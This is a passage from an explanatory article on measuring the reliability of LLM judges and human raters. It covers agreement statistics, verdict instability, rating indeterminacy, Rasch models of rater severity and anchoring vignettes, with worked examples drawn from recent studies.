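| First reviewer: safe | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First reviewer: unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two reviewers who label replies at random can still agree often. If each said "safe" 90 percent of the time without reading anything, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of replies and "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. They would agree on 82 percent by chance, so agreement of 84 percent would be only two percentage points above chance.

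Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows why 0.11 is a fair summary. Of the 18 replies that at least one reviewer called unsafe, the reviewers agreed on only 2, and unsafe replies are presumably what they were looking for.

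Kappa also depends on the mix of replies. If each reviewer had called 50 replies safe and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68. This is why *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) could report a much higher kappa than our reviewers had, even though raw agreement was lower. In that paper, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, agreed on 76 percent of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.51.

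Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among the scores with the disagreement we would expect if we shuffled those scores among the items at random. Alpha is 1 when raters never disagree and 0 when they disagree as much as shuffled scores would. It works with any number of raters, even when some scores are missing, and on a numerical scale it can treat an 8 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than an 8 and a 2. If researchers treat repeated runs of one judge as separate raters, alpha measures how consistently the judge scores the same items.

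### How often LLM judges contradict themselves

*Rating Roulette* (2025) used alpha this way, with three runs per judge. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3, all well below the usual target of 0.8. Even Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3 percent of the time. The judges were more consistent when they rated summaries, though much less so for fluency than for other criteria.

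Some of this instability comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each word. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, found that its temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38 to 100 percent of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable word, so many people assume its verdicts never change.

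Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested whether four AI judges on one cloud platform gave the same verdicts when each was run ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Arena-Hard, where the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 percent of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10 percent. Ayyagari didn't establish the cause but suspects server effects, such as rounding errors that vary with how a server batches requests.

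The flips are concentrated in close calls. On items where Gemini's verdict changed at least once, its flip rate was about 40 percent, close to that of a coin toss. Yagubyan found a similar pattern with 29 pairs of deliberately well-matched replies, which each judge compared 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict. The rate was zero on some questions and 56 percent on one, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie. A majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to have a 95 percent chance of matching the majority of all 50.

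This problem is small for people who only want to rank models, if the judge is steady enough. When Gemini ranked ten models, Ayyagari found the same models in the top three, top five and so on in every run. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less steady, and their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges put roughly 18 to 29 percent of pairs of models in opposite orders, although some answers had been cut short, which affects those figures. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected results, such as a company's stronger model beating its weaker one. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight held for every judge that tested them, so rerunning Gemini alone would have missed some failures.

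Swapping the order of two replies is a separate test, and some recent judges do well on it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) showed each judge 1,850 pairs of replies in both orders, and GPT-6 Astra was the most stable. JEV, a very cheap judge that returns probabilities instead of text, changed its verdict on 95 pairs, or about 5 percent. Its confidence was at least 0.9 in only three of those cases, so lower confidence was a useful warning that a verdict might change with the order.

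Order seems to matter more when the judge reads competing arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models decided legal questions after reading arguments by other models acting as advocates. When the researchers reversed the parties and their arguments, eight of the judge models showed significant positional bias. The researchers also checked how consistent the models were without any arguments. Swap tests need this kind of control because some verdicts would have changed even if the test had been repeated without the swap.

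Rewording can change verdicts too. Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25 percent of cases, though the test covered only ten questions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety policies and recorded which verdicts flipped for each of four judges. For any two judges, less than a fifth of the items that flipped for at least one flipped for both. A majority vote might therefore be steadier than any one judge. The judges could still share the errors that Kohli found, since their verdicts can change on different items and be consistently wrong on the same ones.

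### A coefficient that depends on the items

Cronbach's alpha measures internal consistency, which is different from what Krippendorff's alpha measures. Cronbach's alpha is high if replies that do well on one criterion in a rubric tend to do well on the others too. For yes-or-no criteria, it is known as the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20. It is tempting to report it as the reliability of the judge because it needs only one round of scoring and no trusted answers.

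*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, can't be read as a grade for an LLM judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each including some of the ten claims on a checklist and leaving out others, so the right verdict on every claim was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them, with 4.72 percent of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect marker would have received almost the same mediocre coefficient.

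KR-20 depends partly on how much the answers differ in completeness. If some answers contain nearly all the claims and others hardly any, the ten criteria tend to be met or missed together, and KR-20 is high. When all the answers are about equally complete, this pattern is weak, and KR-20 is low even if the marking is perfect. In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72 percent and varied only how much the answers differed in completeness, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

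Errors can also raise or lower the coefficient. Scattered errors lower it by weakening the link between criteria. When Zhu added errors at the judge's actual rates but scattered them at random, KR-20 averaged 0.470. The judge's real errors were clustered, with several in the same answer or on the same question. If a judge wrongly approves four missing claims in one answer, that answer looks better on four criteria at once, and this counts as consistency and raises the coefficient. Clustering raised KR-20 from 0.470 to 0.522 without making the judge any more accurate, so Zhu regards the near-perfect match with the correct verdicts as partly a coincidence.

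This criticism applies to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which proposes that a reliability below 0.7 is unacceptable and suggests that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Its method varies the prompt, so the results do provide some information about the judge. But its reliability figure is also a ratio that depends on how much the rated samples differ in quality, so a good judge could fail the test if the replies it rated were all similar in quality.

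Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient next to the value that error-free verdicts would give, and reporting error rates directly. The error rates were far more informative about Claude Haiku 4.5, which was lenient: it accepted 10.4 percent of the missing claims and rejected 0.1 percent of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which lines to rewrite. The figures come from one judge and one artificial set of answers, but the argument about what KR-20 can separate is mathematical and doesn't depend on them.

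### When more than one rating is defensible

Calculating an error rate requires correct answers, but most teams can't construct replies whose helpfulness or toxicity they know in advance. They usually ask several people to rate each item, treat the majority's answer as the "gold label", and choose the LLM judge that matches it most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this procedure can select the wrong judge.

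They are concerned with items that have more than one defensible rating, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. This differs from disagreement between people, because a single rater can think two answers are both reasonable. For example, the comment "Nice work, genius" under a holiday photo could be friendly or sarcastic. The rater lacks the context to tell, and her instructions may not say whether mild sarcasm counts as toxic. If we asked for every answer she would accept, she would tick both "toxic" and "not toxic", which together make up her response set. If the form allows only one tick, she has to choose, and her choice may be little more than habit.

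Forced choices lose information, as two imaginary crowds show:

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Answers on a one-tick form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% toxic, 50% not |
| Crowd 2 | 0% | 0% | 100%, who pick at random | 50% toxic, 50% not |

Suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least three quarters of people could reasonably call toxic. It should hide the comment if the raters are like Crowd 2 and leave it up if they are like Crowd 1, but the two crowds' forms look identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the form has an option for every possible response set. Here, that would mean adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Reducing the forced choices to one gold label also discards the 50–50 split.

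Differences in how raters resolve their doubts harm validation. Suppose people give ambiguous comments the benefit of the doubt and tick "not toxic". Judge X sees the same two readings as they do, but ticks "toxic" to be careful. Judge Y never notices the second reading and ticks "not toxic" for all these comments. Y matches the gold label every time and X never does, although X understands the comments the same way the raters do. A website that wants to hide borderline comments would do better with X, but the standard procedure would choose Y.

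Guerdan and colleagues propose asking both people and judges for response sets. For each item, the tester estimates how likely people and the judge are to accept each answer, then picks the judge whose probabilities are closest to the people's. In the final version of the paper, they tested 9 commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges chosen by standard methods performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen this way. This was the worst case, so the typical gap could be much smaller.

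The most striking example concerns toxicity. In an earlier version of the paper, which compared eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first when judged against forced choices, while Mistral Small, the best judge by response sets, came seventh. But the people who rated those comments had never given response sets. According to another version of the case study, the data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say", so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". If none would, Claude's consistency with people's filtering decisions was 0.61 and Mistral's was 0.06. If 30 percent would, Claude's was 0.55 and Mistral's was 0.84. The case study is therefore good evidence that the missing information matters, but weaker evidence that Mistral Small was the better judge.

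A clearer form can also save money. In simulations with artificial raters, one rating per item on a form that covered every response set was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form that didn't.

### Preferences made up on the spot

Response sets help when raters have a view that the form can't express, but sometimes raters may have no view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this worry about preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway.

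Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these "non-attitudes" from constructed preferences, which people assemble during the task from whatever happens to seem relevant. They propose four tests of whether a preference is stable:

- Does the person rate the same item alike on different occasions?
- Does she rate equivalent wordings alike?
- Does her preference survive a change of order?
- Does she take a consistent position across different items that involve the same value?

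The researchers applied some of these tests to two public data sets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies out of 100, they found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which can seem balanced or evasive. These proportions describe only ratings selected for being inconsistent, and the researchers had to use judgement to sort them.

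In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. For prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Raters can also interpret a criterion such as "helpful" or "harmless" differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. All three might agree that a frightened patient needs facts, comfort and a next step, yet score the same reply differently because each judges helpfulness by only one of those needs. In the terms used earlier, they have the same stated standard but different applied standards. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that each rater can be perfectly consistent, so retesting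 won't reveal the difference. A developer might conclude that the raters have different values and train a personalised model for each, when a clearer rubric would have been enough. To tell which is the case, the developer could interview raters about how they read the criterion, or look for items on which groups of otherwise similar raters diverge.

Unstable ratings can affect what a model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts.

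I would be cautious about that last step.

Somebody who scores almost every prompt near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look stable because their scores are near the top of the scale. Removing the less consistent raters would then replace the whole group's standard with that of its strictest members. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better models.

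### What consistency can rule out

If only one verdict on an item can be right, a judge that prefers reply A in one order and reply B in the other must be wrong once. Its error rate over both orders is therefore at least half the share of pairs on which it flips. JEV flipped on 95 of 1,850 pairs, so at least 2.6 percent of its verdicts were wrong.

A judge that never changes its verdict could still be wrong every time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports results for four judges on JudgeBench, a set of paired replies with reference answers. When swapping the order of the replies changed a judge's preference, its original verdict was right 47 to 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. When the preference stayed the same, the verdict was right 60 to 69 percent of the time. Discarding the verdicts that changed would help, but 31 to 40 percent of the remaining verdicts would still be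 wrong.

Repeating a rating doesn't show that the standard behind it is sound. *LLM Judges as Raters* describes its essay judges as "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". If a chatbot gives its own reply about compound interest an 8 ten times in a row, we can be fairly confident that the 8 wasn't a fluke, but not that the reply deserves it.

Inconsistency doesn't always count against a rater. When two ratings are defensible, a rater who alternates between them may be reflecting a real ambiguity in the item. A rater who always chooses the same one will have better test–retest scores, but her ratings won't show that the item was ambiguous.

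## Separating a rater's strictness from the quality of what is rated

A reviewer who takes 3 points off everything she reads causes the most trouble when different raters mark different work, because a score then depends partly on who marked it. Exam researchers have long used a statistical model to deal with this, and in 2026 several applied it to language models.

### The many-facet Rasch model

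The many-facet Rasch model treats a score as the result of several "facets", such as the work, the rater and the criterion. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it like this:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − τ_k

For an essay, the symbols mean:

- P_k is the probability that the rater gives the score k, and P_{k−1} is the probability that she gives the score just below it. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of the higher score.
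- θ (theta) is the quality of the essay.
- α (alpha) is the severity of the rater. It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's or Cronbach's alpha.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the criterion, i.e. how hard it is to score well on it whoever does the marking.
- τ_k (tau) is the threshold for the score k. It is high if raters are reluctant to go from k−1 to k, as they often are with the top score.

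Suppose an essay's quality is 2, the criterion's difficulty is 0.5 and the threshold is 0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds are 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 2. The odds are e² ≈ 7.4, so when she chooses between the two scores, she gives the higher one 88 percent of the time. For a severe rater with a severity of 1, the log-odds are 0.5, and she gives the higher score 62 percent of the time.

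The model uses log-odds because a harsh rater can't take 3 points off an essay that deserves a 2 out of 10. On the log-odds scale, the same severity changes scores near the middle a lot and scores near either end very little.

Software finds the values of θ, α, δ and τ that make the actual scores most probable. The idea is easier to see in plain points. Ana and Ben mark essays out of 10 for argument and clarity. Ana marks essay A, Ben marks essay B, and both mark C and D:

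| Essay | Ana (argument, clarity) | Ben (argument, clarity) | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8 | not marked | 7.5 | 6 |
| B | not marked | 5, 6 | 5.5 | 7 |
| C | 6, 7 | 3, 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 7 | 7 |

By raw averages, A beats B by 2 points. But Ben's scores are 3 points below Ana's on both C and D. If we set their average severity to zero, Ana's severity is −1.5 and Ben's is 1.5, so we subtract 1.5 from her scores and add 1.5 to his. B then beats A by 1 point. We can check this ranking without a model, since Ana rated A below D and Ben rated B equal to D.

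The calculation needs the essays that both Ana and Ben marked. If Ana had marked only A and Ben only B, nobody could tell whether Ben was harsh or B was worse.

LLM judges are cheap enough that each one can mark every essay. Raw averages then rank the essays fairly because the same raters marked them all, and a model that separates strictness from quality is mainly useful for measuring the raters.

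### How much LLM judges differ in severity

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring audit, set its hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each model marked each of its essays at least three times.

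On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. Yet every judge's scores had a correlation with the human scores of between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't change when a rater shifts every score by the same amount, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation wouldn't know whether it was lenient or harsh.

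The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nothing is known about the markers. Sonnet's 189 points could partly reflect generous marking on those websites, but the 219-point gap between the two judges doesn't depend on the human scores. The English essays allow a better comparison because two trained people marked each one. Those two differed in average severity by at most 1 percent of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge was 15 to 33 percent. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people isn't quite fair, but the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much on a measure that allows for this.

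Severity matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays, meaning that the human scores would have passed them. The audit then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the judge's average offset from those scores, and removed it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10 percent of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1 to 16 percent, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong.

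A judge's severity can vary with the quality of the work, in which case no single correction can remove it. In two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones. One set showed no such pattern, and in the last, the judges were harsher on weak essays. A correction also may not carry over to another rubric. When judges gave one overall score instead of scoring five criteria, some became considerably harsher or more lenient on the same essays.

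Running a judge again doesn't help much. Nine of the twelve judges reached the audit's reliability target of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even the best judge had a larger error than the typical difference between two trained people.

The audit also tested whether correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. It found no reliable change, but the test could have detected only large ones. Severity is therefore a clear problem for anyone who uses uncorrected scores, for instance with a pass mark, but it is less clear whether it is a problem for choosing between judges.

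### When the judge changes version

Five pairs of judges in the audit were an older and a newer model from the same company. In every pair, the newer model had a different severity:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

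A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. The Sonnet line first became more lenient and then much harsher, so we can't predict from past updates whether the next one will be harsher or more lenient. The audit ran every model on one cloud platform and can't rule out that changes to the platform's software caused part of the shifts.

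Agreement with human scores changed along with severity in four of the five pairs, whereas *LLM Judges as Raters* had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement stays the same. Checking severity directly is still more useful than checking agreement because it shows the size and direction of the change. The tester gives both versions the same anchor essays and compares their average scores. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the small Opus shift took about a hundred.

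The check requires scores from the old version, which can become impossible to get. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, became unavailable halfway through the audit. It makes sense to have a judge mark the anchor essays while it is still available and to keep the scores.

### The halo effect

Severity is one number for each rater, but a rater can also distort the pattern of scores within a piece of work. The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of the work influences her scores on separate criteria. For example, if the reply about compound interest is elegantly written, a reviewer might give it a high score for correctness without checking the calculation.

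Scores for clarity and correctness will then rise and fall together. But they might do that anyway if chatbots that write clearly also tend to calculate correctly. To separate these two explanations, the audit used the Rasch model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. It then measured how strongly the differences between a judge's actual and predicted scores correlated across criteria.

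The audit compares this correlation in LLM judges and trained people but leaves open which group shows more halo, partly because the figures depend so much on the analysis. The judges averaged 0.26 on the Brazilian essays, and the first comparison suggested that they showed more halo than the people, who had marked different essays on different criteria. When the judges marked some of the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, they showed less halo. In one set, the median judge had a correlation of 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two people. In the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. The same people's correlations had been between 0 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to their scores alone.

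Scoring each criterion in a separate request is a fairly easy way to reduce halo. When six of the judges did this, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Halo also raises internal consistency coefficients such as KR-20, as the clustered errors in Zhu's test did.

### Questions that work differently for different raters

The basic Rasch model assumes that each rater is equally strict on every question. In surveys, this kind of assumption often fails. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage* gives the example of an economy that seems moderate to a Yemeni but destitute to a Kuwaiti. Survey researchers use the term differential item functioning for cases where people in the same situation give different answers because the question or its scale works differently for them.

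An analyst can test whether a rater is more or less severe on particular questions by adding a term to the model for each pair of rater and question. If the term is zero, the rater is as severe on that question as their overall severity predicts. Sachdeva and Boudol did this with nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rated social media comments for hate speech. The ten questions ranged from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Ratings by more than 11,000 people fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty, so the LLMs' severities were on a human scale.

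A higher score here means a more hateful comment, so a "severe" rater is one who is less likely to call a comment hateful. All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, but 30 of the 90 extra terms differed significantly from zero. Even allowing for their low severity, all nine were unusually likely to label a comment as hate speech overall. They were generally less likely than expected to label it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol concluded that the LLMs interpreted the extreme questions more literally than people did and applied the general label more broadly. A single correction for severity would have made some of these answers worse.

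The same method can show whether a rater treats some groups differently. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. The order of the questions also affected ratings by the four least capable models. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the genocide question first, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by almost half.

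The LLMs' thresholds had a different fault. On a working scale, "strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree", but the thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The LLMs still agreed well with one another on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. People had trouble with these questions too, and the researchers who built the data set had already reduced the human answers on genocide to yes or no.

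### Anchoring vignettes

All of this requires several raters to score the same work. Self-ratings have no shared work because each person rates only herself, so they are like essays A and B without C and D. Anchoring vignettes give everyone the same items to rate.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed the method for surveys on subjects such as political freedom, where people interpret identical questions in different ways. It works as follows:

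1. Write a few short descriptions of imaginary people, the vignettes, from the lowest level of the quality in question to the highest.
2. Ask each respondent to rate herself and everyone in the vignettes on the same scale.
3. Replace her self-rating with its position among her ratings of the vignettes.

Suppose a company asks its human reviewers how careful they are, from 1 to 5. In the vignettes, Ruth reads each reply once and scores it. Sam also recalculates any sum that looks wrong. Uma recalculates every sum and looks up every factual claim. With three vignettes there are seven positions: 1 is below Ruth, 2 is level with her, 3 is between Ruth and Sam, and so on up to 7, which is above Uma. Two reviewers, Joan and Karl, both give themselves a 4:

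| | Ruth | Sam | Uma | Self-rating | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 (above Uma) |
| Karl | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 (level with Sam) |

Joan claims to be more careful than somebody who checks everything, while Karl claims only to check what looks wrong. If Karl had also given Uma a 4, the analyst would have to record his position as a range from 4 to 6. Poorly chosen vignettes produce many such ties, and *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) develops ways to evaluate and choose vignettes. King and colleagues also offered a statistical model as an alternative to recoding, to reduce the cost of the survey.

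The method depends on two assumptions, which Untong and Piromsombat's *Correcting Scale Perception Bias in Measuring Subjective Variables Using Anchoring Vignette* calls vignette equivalence and response consistency. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level. It fails if Joan imagines Ruth as a careless beginner and Karl imagines her as an expert who needs only one reading. Response consistency means that a respondent uses the same scale for herself as for the people in the vignettes. It fails if Karl marks Sam down for skipping a sum but doesn't mark himself down for doing the same because he remembers how tired he was.

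Wand (2013) points out in *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data* that vignettes replace the assumption that everyone uses the scale the same way with a new set of assumptions.

The correction can change results. *Personality traits and academic performance* (2021) used vignettes with first-year students at a Dutch university. Conscientious students did better, but the estimated link was much stronger before the self-ratings were corrected. The study calls the uncorrected estimates biased, which is right only if the two assumptions hold. A stronger test would compare corrected self-ratings with an outside measure, such as the public records of who voted and medical tests of health mentioned in *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method. But researchers mostly want vignettes for subjects that have no such measure, and success on the test might not carry over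 to those harder subjects.

*Improving Anchoring Vignettes* reports experiments from a telephone survey and an online survey. Vignettes can help communicate what a question means, so their influence on the self-rating isn't necessarily a bias. However, when the researchers asked people to compare themselves directly with the person in the vignette, the equivalent of asking Karl whether he is more careful than Sam, the answers were inconsistent and less informative. This casts some doubt on response consistency, since people who use one scale for both ratings should find the comparison easy, but the combined question may also simply be confusing.

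### Could vignettes work with language models?

No published study seems to have tested anchoring vignettes on language models directly. In such a test, the chatbot would rate its own reply about compound interest and three fixed replies to the same question. If it gave the fixed replies 8, 9 and 10, its own 8 would only match the worst of them. The vignettes could be real replies instead of descriptions, which would leave less open to interpretation and should help with vignette equivalence.

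Response consistency is more doubtful. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models' descriptions of themselves change with the order of the options and the direction of the scale. Their answers also become more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as a questionnaire goes on. If a model inflates its rating of itself but not its ratings of the vignettes, it will rank too high among them.

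Models also have habits that could blur the positions:

- They repeat themselves. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested 37 models on human questionnaires, describes models that settle on one answer early, such as 4, and reuse it for similarly worded questions. If the vignettes and the self-rating were in one prompt, this would create false ties.
- They avoid the bottom of the scale. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), models answering survey questions about computers and mobile devices chose the lowest category only about 1.3 percent of the time, even with relevant background information about the person they were playing. That was less than a tenth of the human rate. Poor vignettes would then get much the same score as mediocre ones.
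- They favour certain words. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important". This is less of a problem, because the preference should affect the self-rating and the vignettes alike, and the recoding would remove it as long as the vignettes still got different scores.

The closest thing to a test of response consistency compares a model's ratings of its own writing with another model's ratings of the same writing. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 survey answers, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. Claude and GPT-4o then rated the answers. On average, Claude's ratings were 0.23 points below the intended ones and GPT-4o's were 0.15 below, and the two models gave the same rating 86 percent of the time. So GPT-4o shared Claude's main error,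 and if anything Claude was slightly harder on its own writing.

A third method used a separate model to measure how similar each answer was to fixed example statements. Its errors varied four times as much as Claude's, which Vera Pichardo takes as a sign that LLM ratings look more precise than they are. But Claude matched the intended rating more often, 73 percent of the time compared with 50 percent, and a more accurate rater will naturally have smaller errors.

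The study offers only limited reassurance about vignettes, because Claude was judging how satisfied an imaginary customer sounded, or how likely to buy something, and had no opportunity to favour its own work. A better test would include one of the chatbot's own replies among the vignettes, unlabelled, and then show it again labelled as its own. If the score changed with the label, response consistency would have failed.

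### Raters who measure something else

The Rasch model and vignettes can both correct for a rater who uses the scale differently, but not for one who is measuring a different quality. Suppose a reviewer scores three replies for clarity and gives them 8, 6 and 4, while a judge that rewards length gives them 3, 5 and 7. Adding a point to each of the judge's scores makes the averages match, but the judge still gives its highest score to the reply that the reviewer scored lowest.

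In the essay audit, subtracting each judge's average offset reduced the typical error on the Brazilian essays only from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error must come from the human scores, which are far from perfect. The rest includes disagreement about which essays are better, and correcting for severity can't remove that disagreement.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Eight people and 17 fairly small open-weight LLMs scored each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues fitted separate Rasch models to the people and the LLMs so that neither group's strictness affected the comparison. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only the three experts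 and the seven largest LLMs, so using better raters in both groups removed much of the difference.

To find out which cases were hard to judge, they then measured how far the actual scores for each summary and criterion were from those the model predicted. The rank correlation between people's and LLMs' errors was about 0.09, and using the better raters didn't improve it. Consistency was harder for the LLMs, perhaps because it requires checking a summary against the article, and coherence was harder for the people. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence of a difference between people and LLMs than it seems, because a measure based on a few raters' errors is noisy and noise pulls correlations towards zero. The result also doesn't cover the strongest LLMs, since none of those tested had more than 14 billion parameters.

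Large gaps between actual and predicted scores can alert a tester to a rater who is measuring something else, and so can vignettes. If the best of these fixed replies is also the shortest, a chatbot that rewards length will rank them in the wrong order. But the Rasch model estimates quality only from the raters' scores. If most judges on a panel reward length, the one judge that scores clarity will therefore look faulty, as it would under the Dawid–Skene model.

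## Experiments that change the written standard

A developer whose judge rewards length instead of clarity can rewrite the rubric. To find out whether the judge follows the new rubric, a tester has it score the same items under each version, with nothing else changed, and compares the scores. If a score stays the same where the new rubric requires a different one, the judge was applying something other than the written rubric.

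The test needs a control, because Yagubyan's results showed that verdicts can change when somebody rewords a prompt without changing its meaning.

### Two definitions and a paraphrase

Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, ran this test with a control. They took 25 definitions of six contested concepts from published studies and coding manuals. Under each definition, three models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5) labelled the same texts as included, excluded, or indeterminate if the text lacked a fact the definition required.

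On these four texts, all three models changed their label with the definition, and their explanations cited the clause that differed:

| Text | Included if the definition | Excluded if the definition |
|---|---|---|
| About a dozen people protest outside a high school | requires three protesters | requires 50 |
| Dozens of nurses picket a hospital during a strike | counts strikes as protests | leaves strikes out |
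| Militants stab a government minister, who survives | counts failed assassinations | requires the target to die |
| Gunmen kill an army general | counts attacks on soldiers as terrorism | treats civilians as terrorism's main victims |

Definition sensitivity is the share of texts that get different labels under two competing definitions, averaged over all pairs of definitions. The paraphrase floor is the same share for two wordings of one definition. For example, when Gemma labelled texts about protests, changing the definition changed 39.5 percent of labels and changing only the wording changed 5.6 percent. The full results were as follows, with the paraphrase floor in brackets:

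| Concept | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% (5.6%) | 44.1% (8.7%) | 47.1% (12.0%) |
| Assassination | 53.7% (11.7%) | 40.3% (15.2%) | 48.6% (12.1%) |
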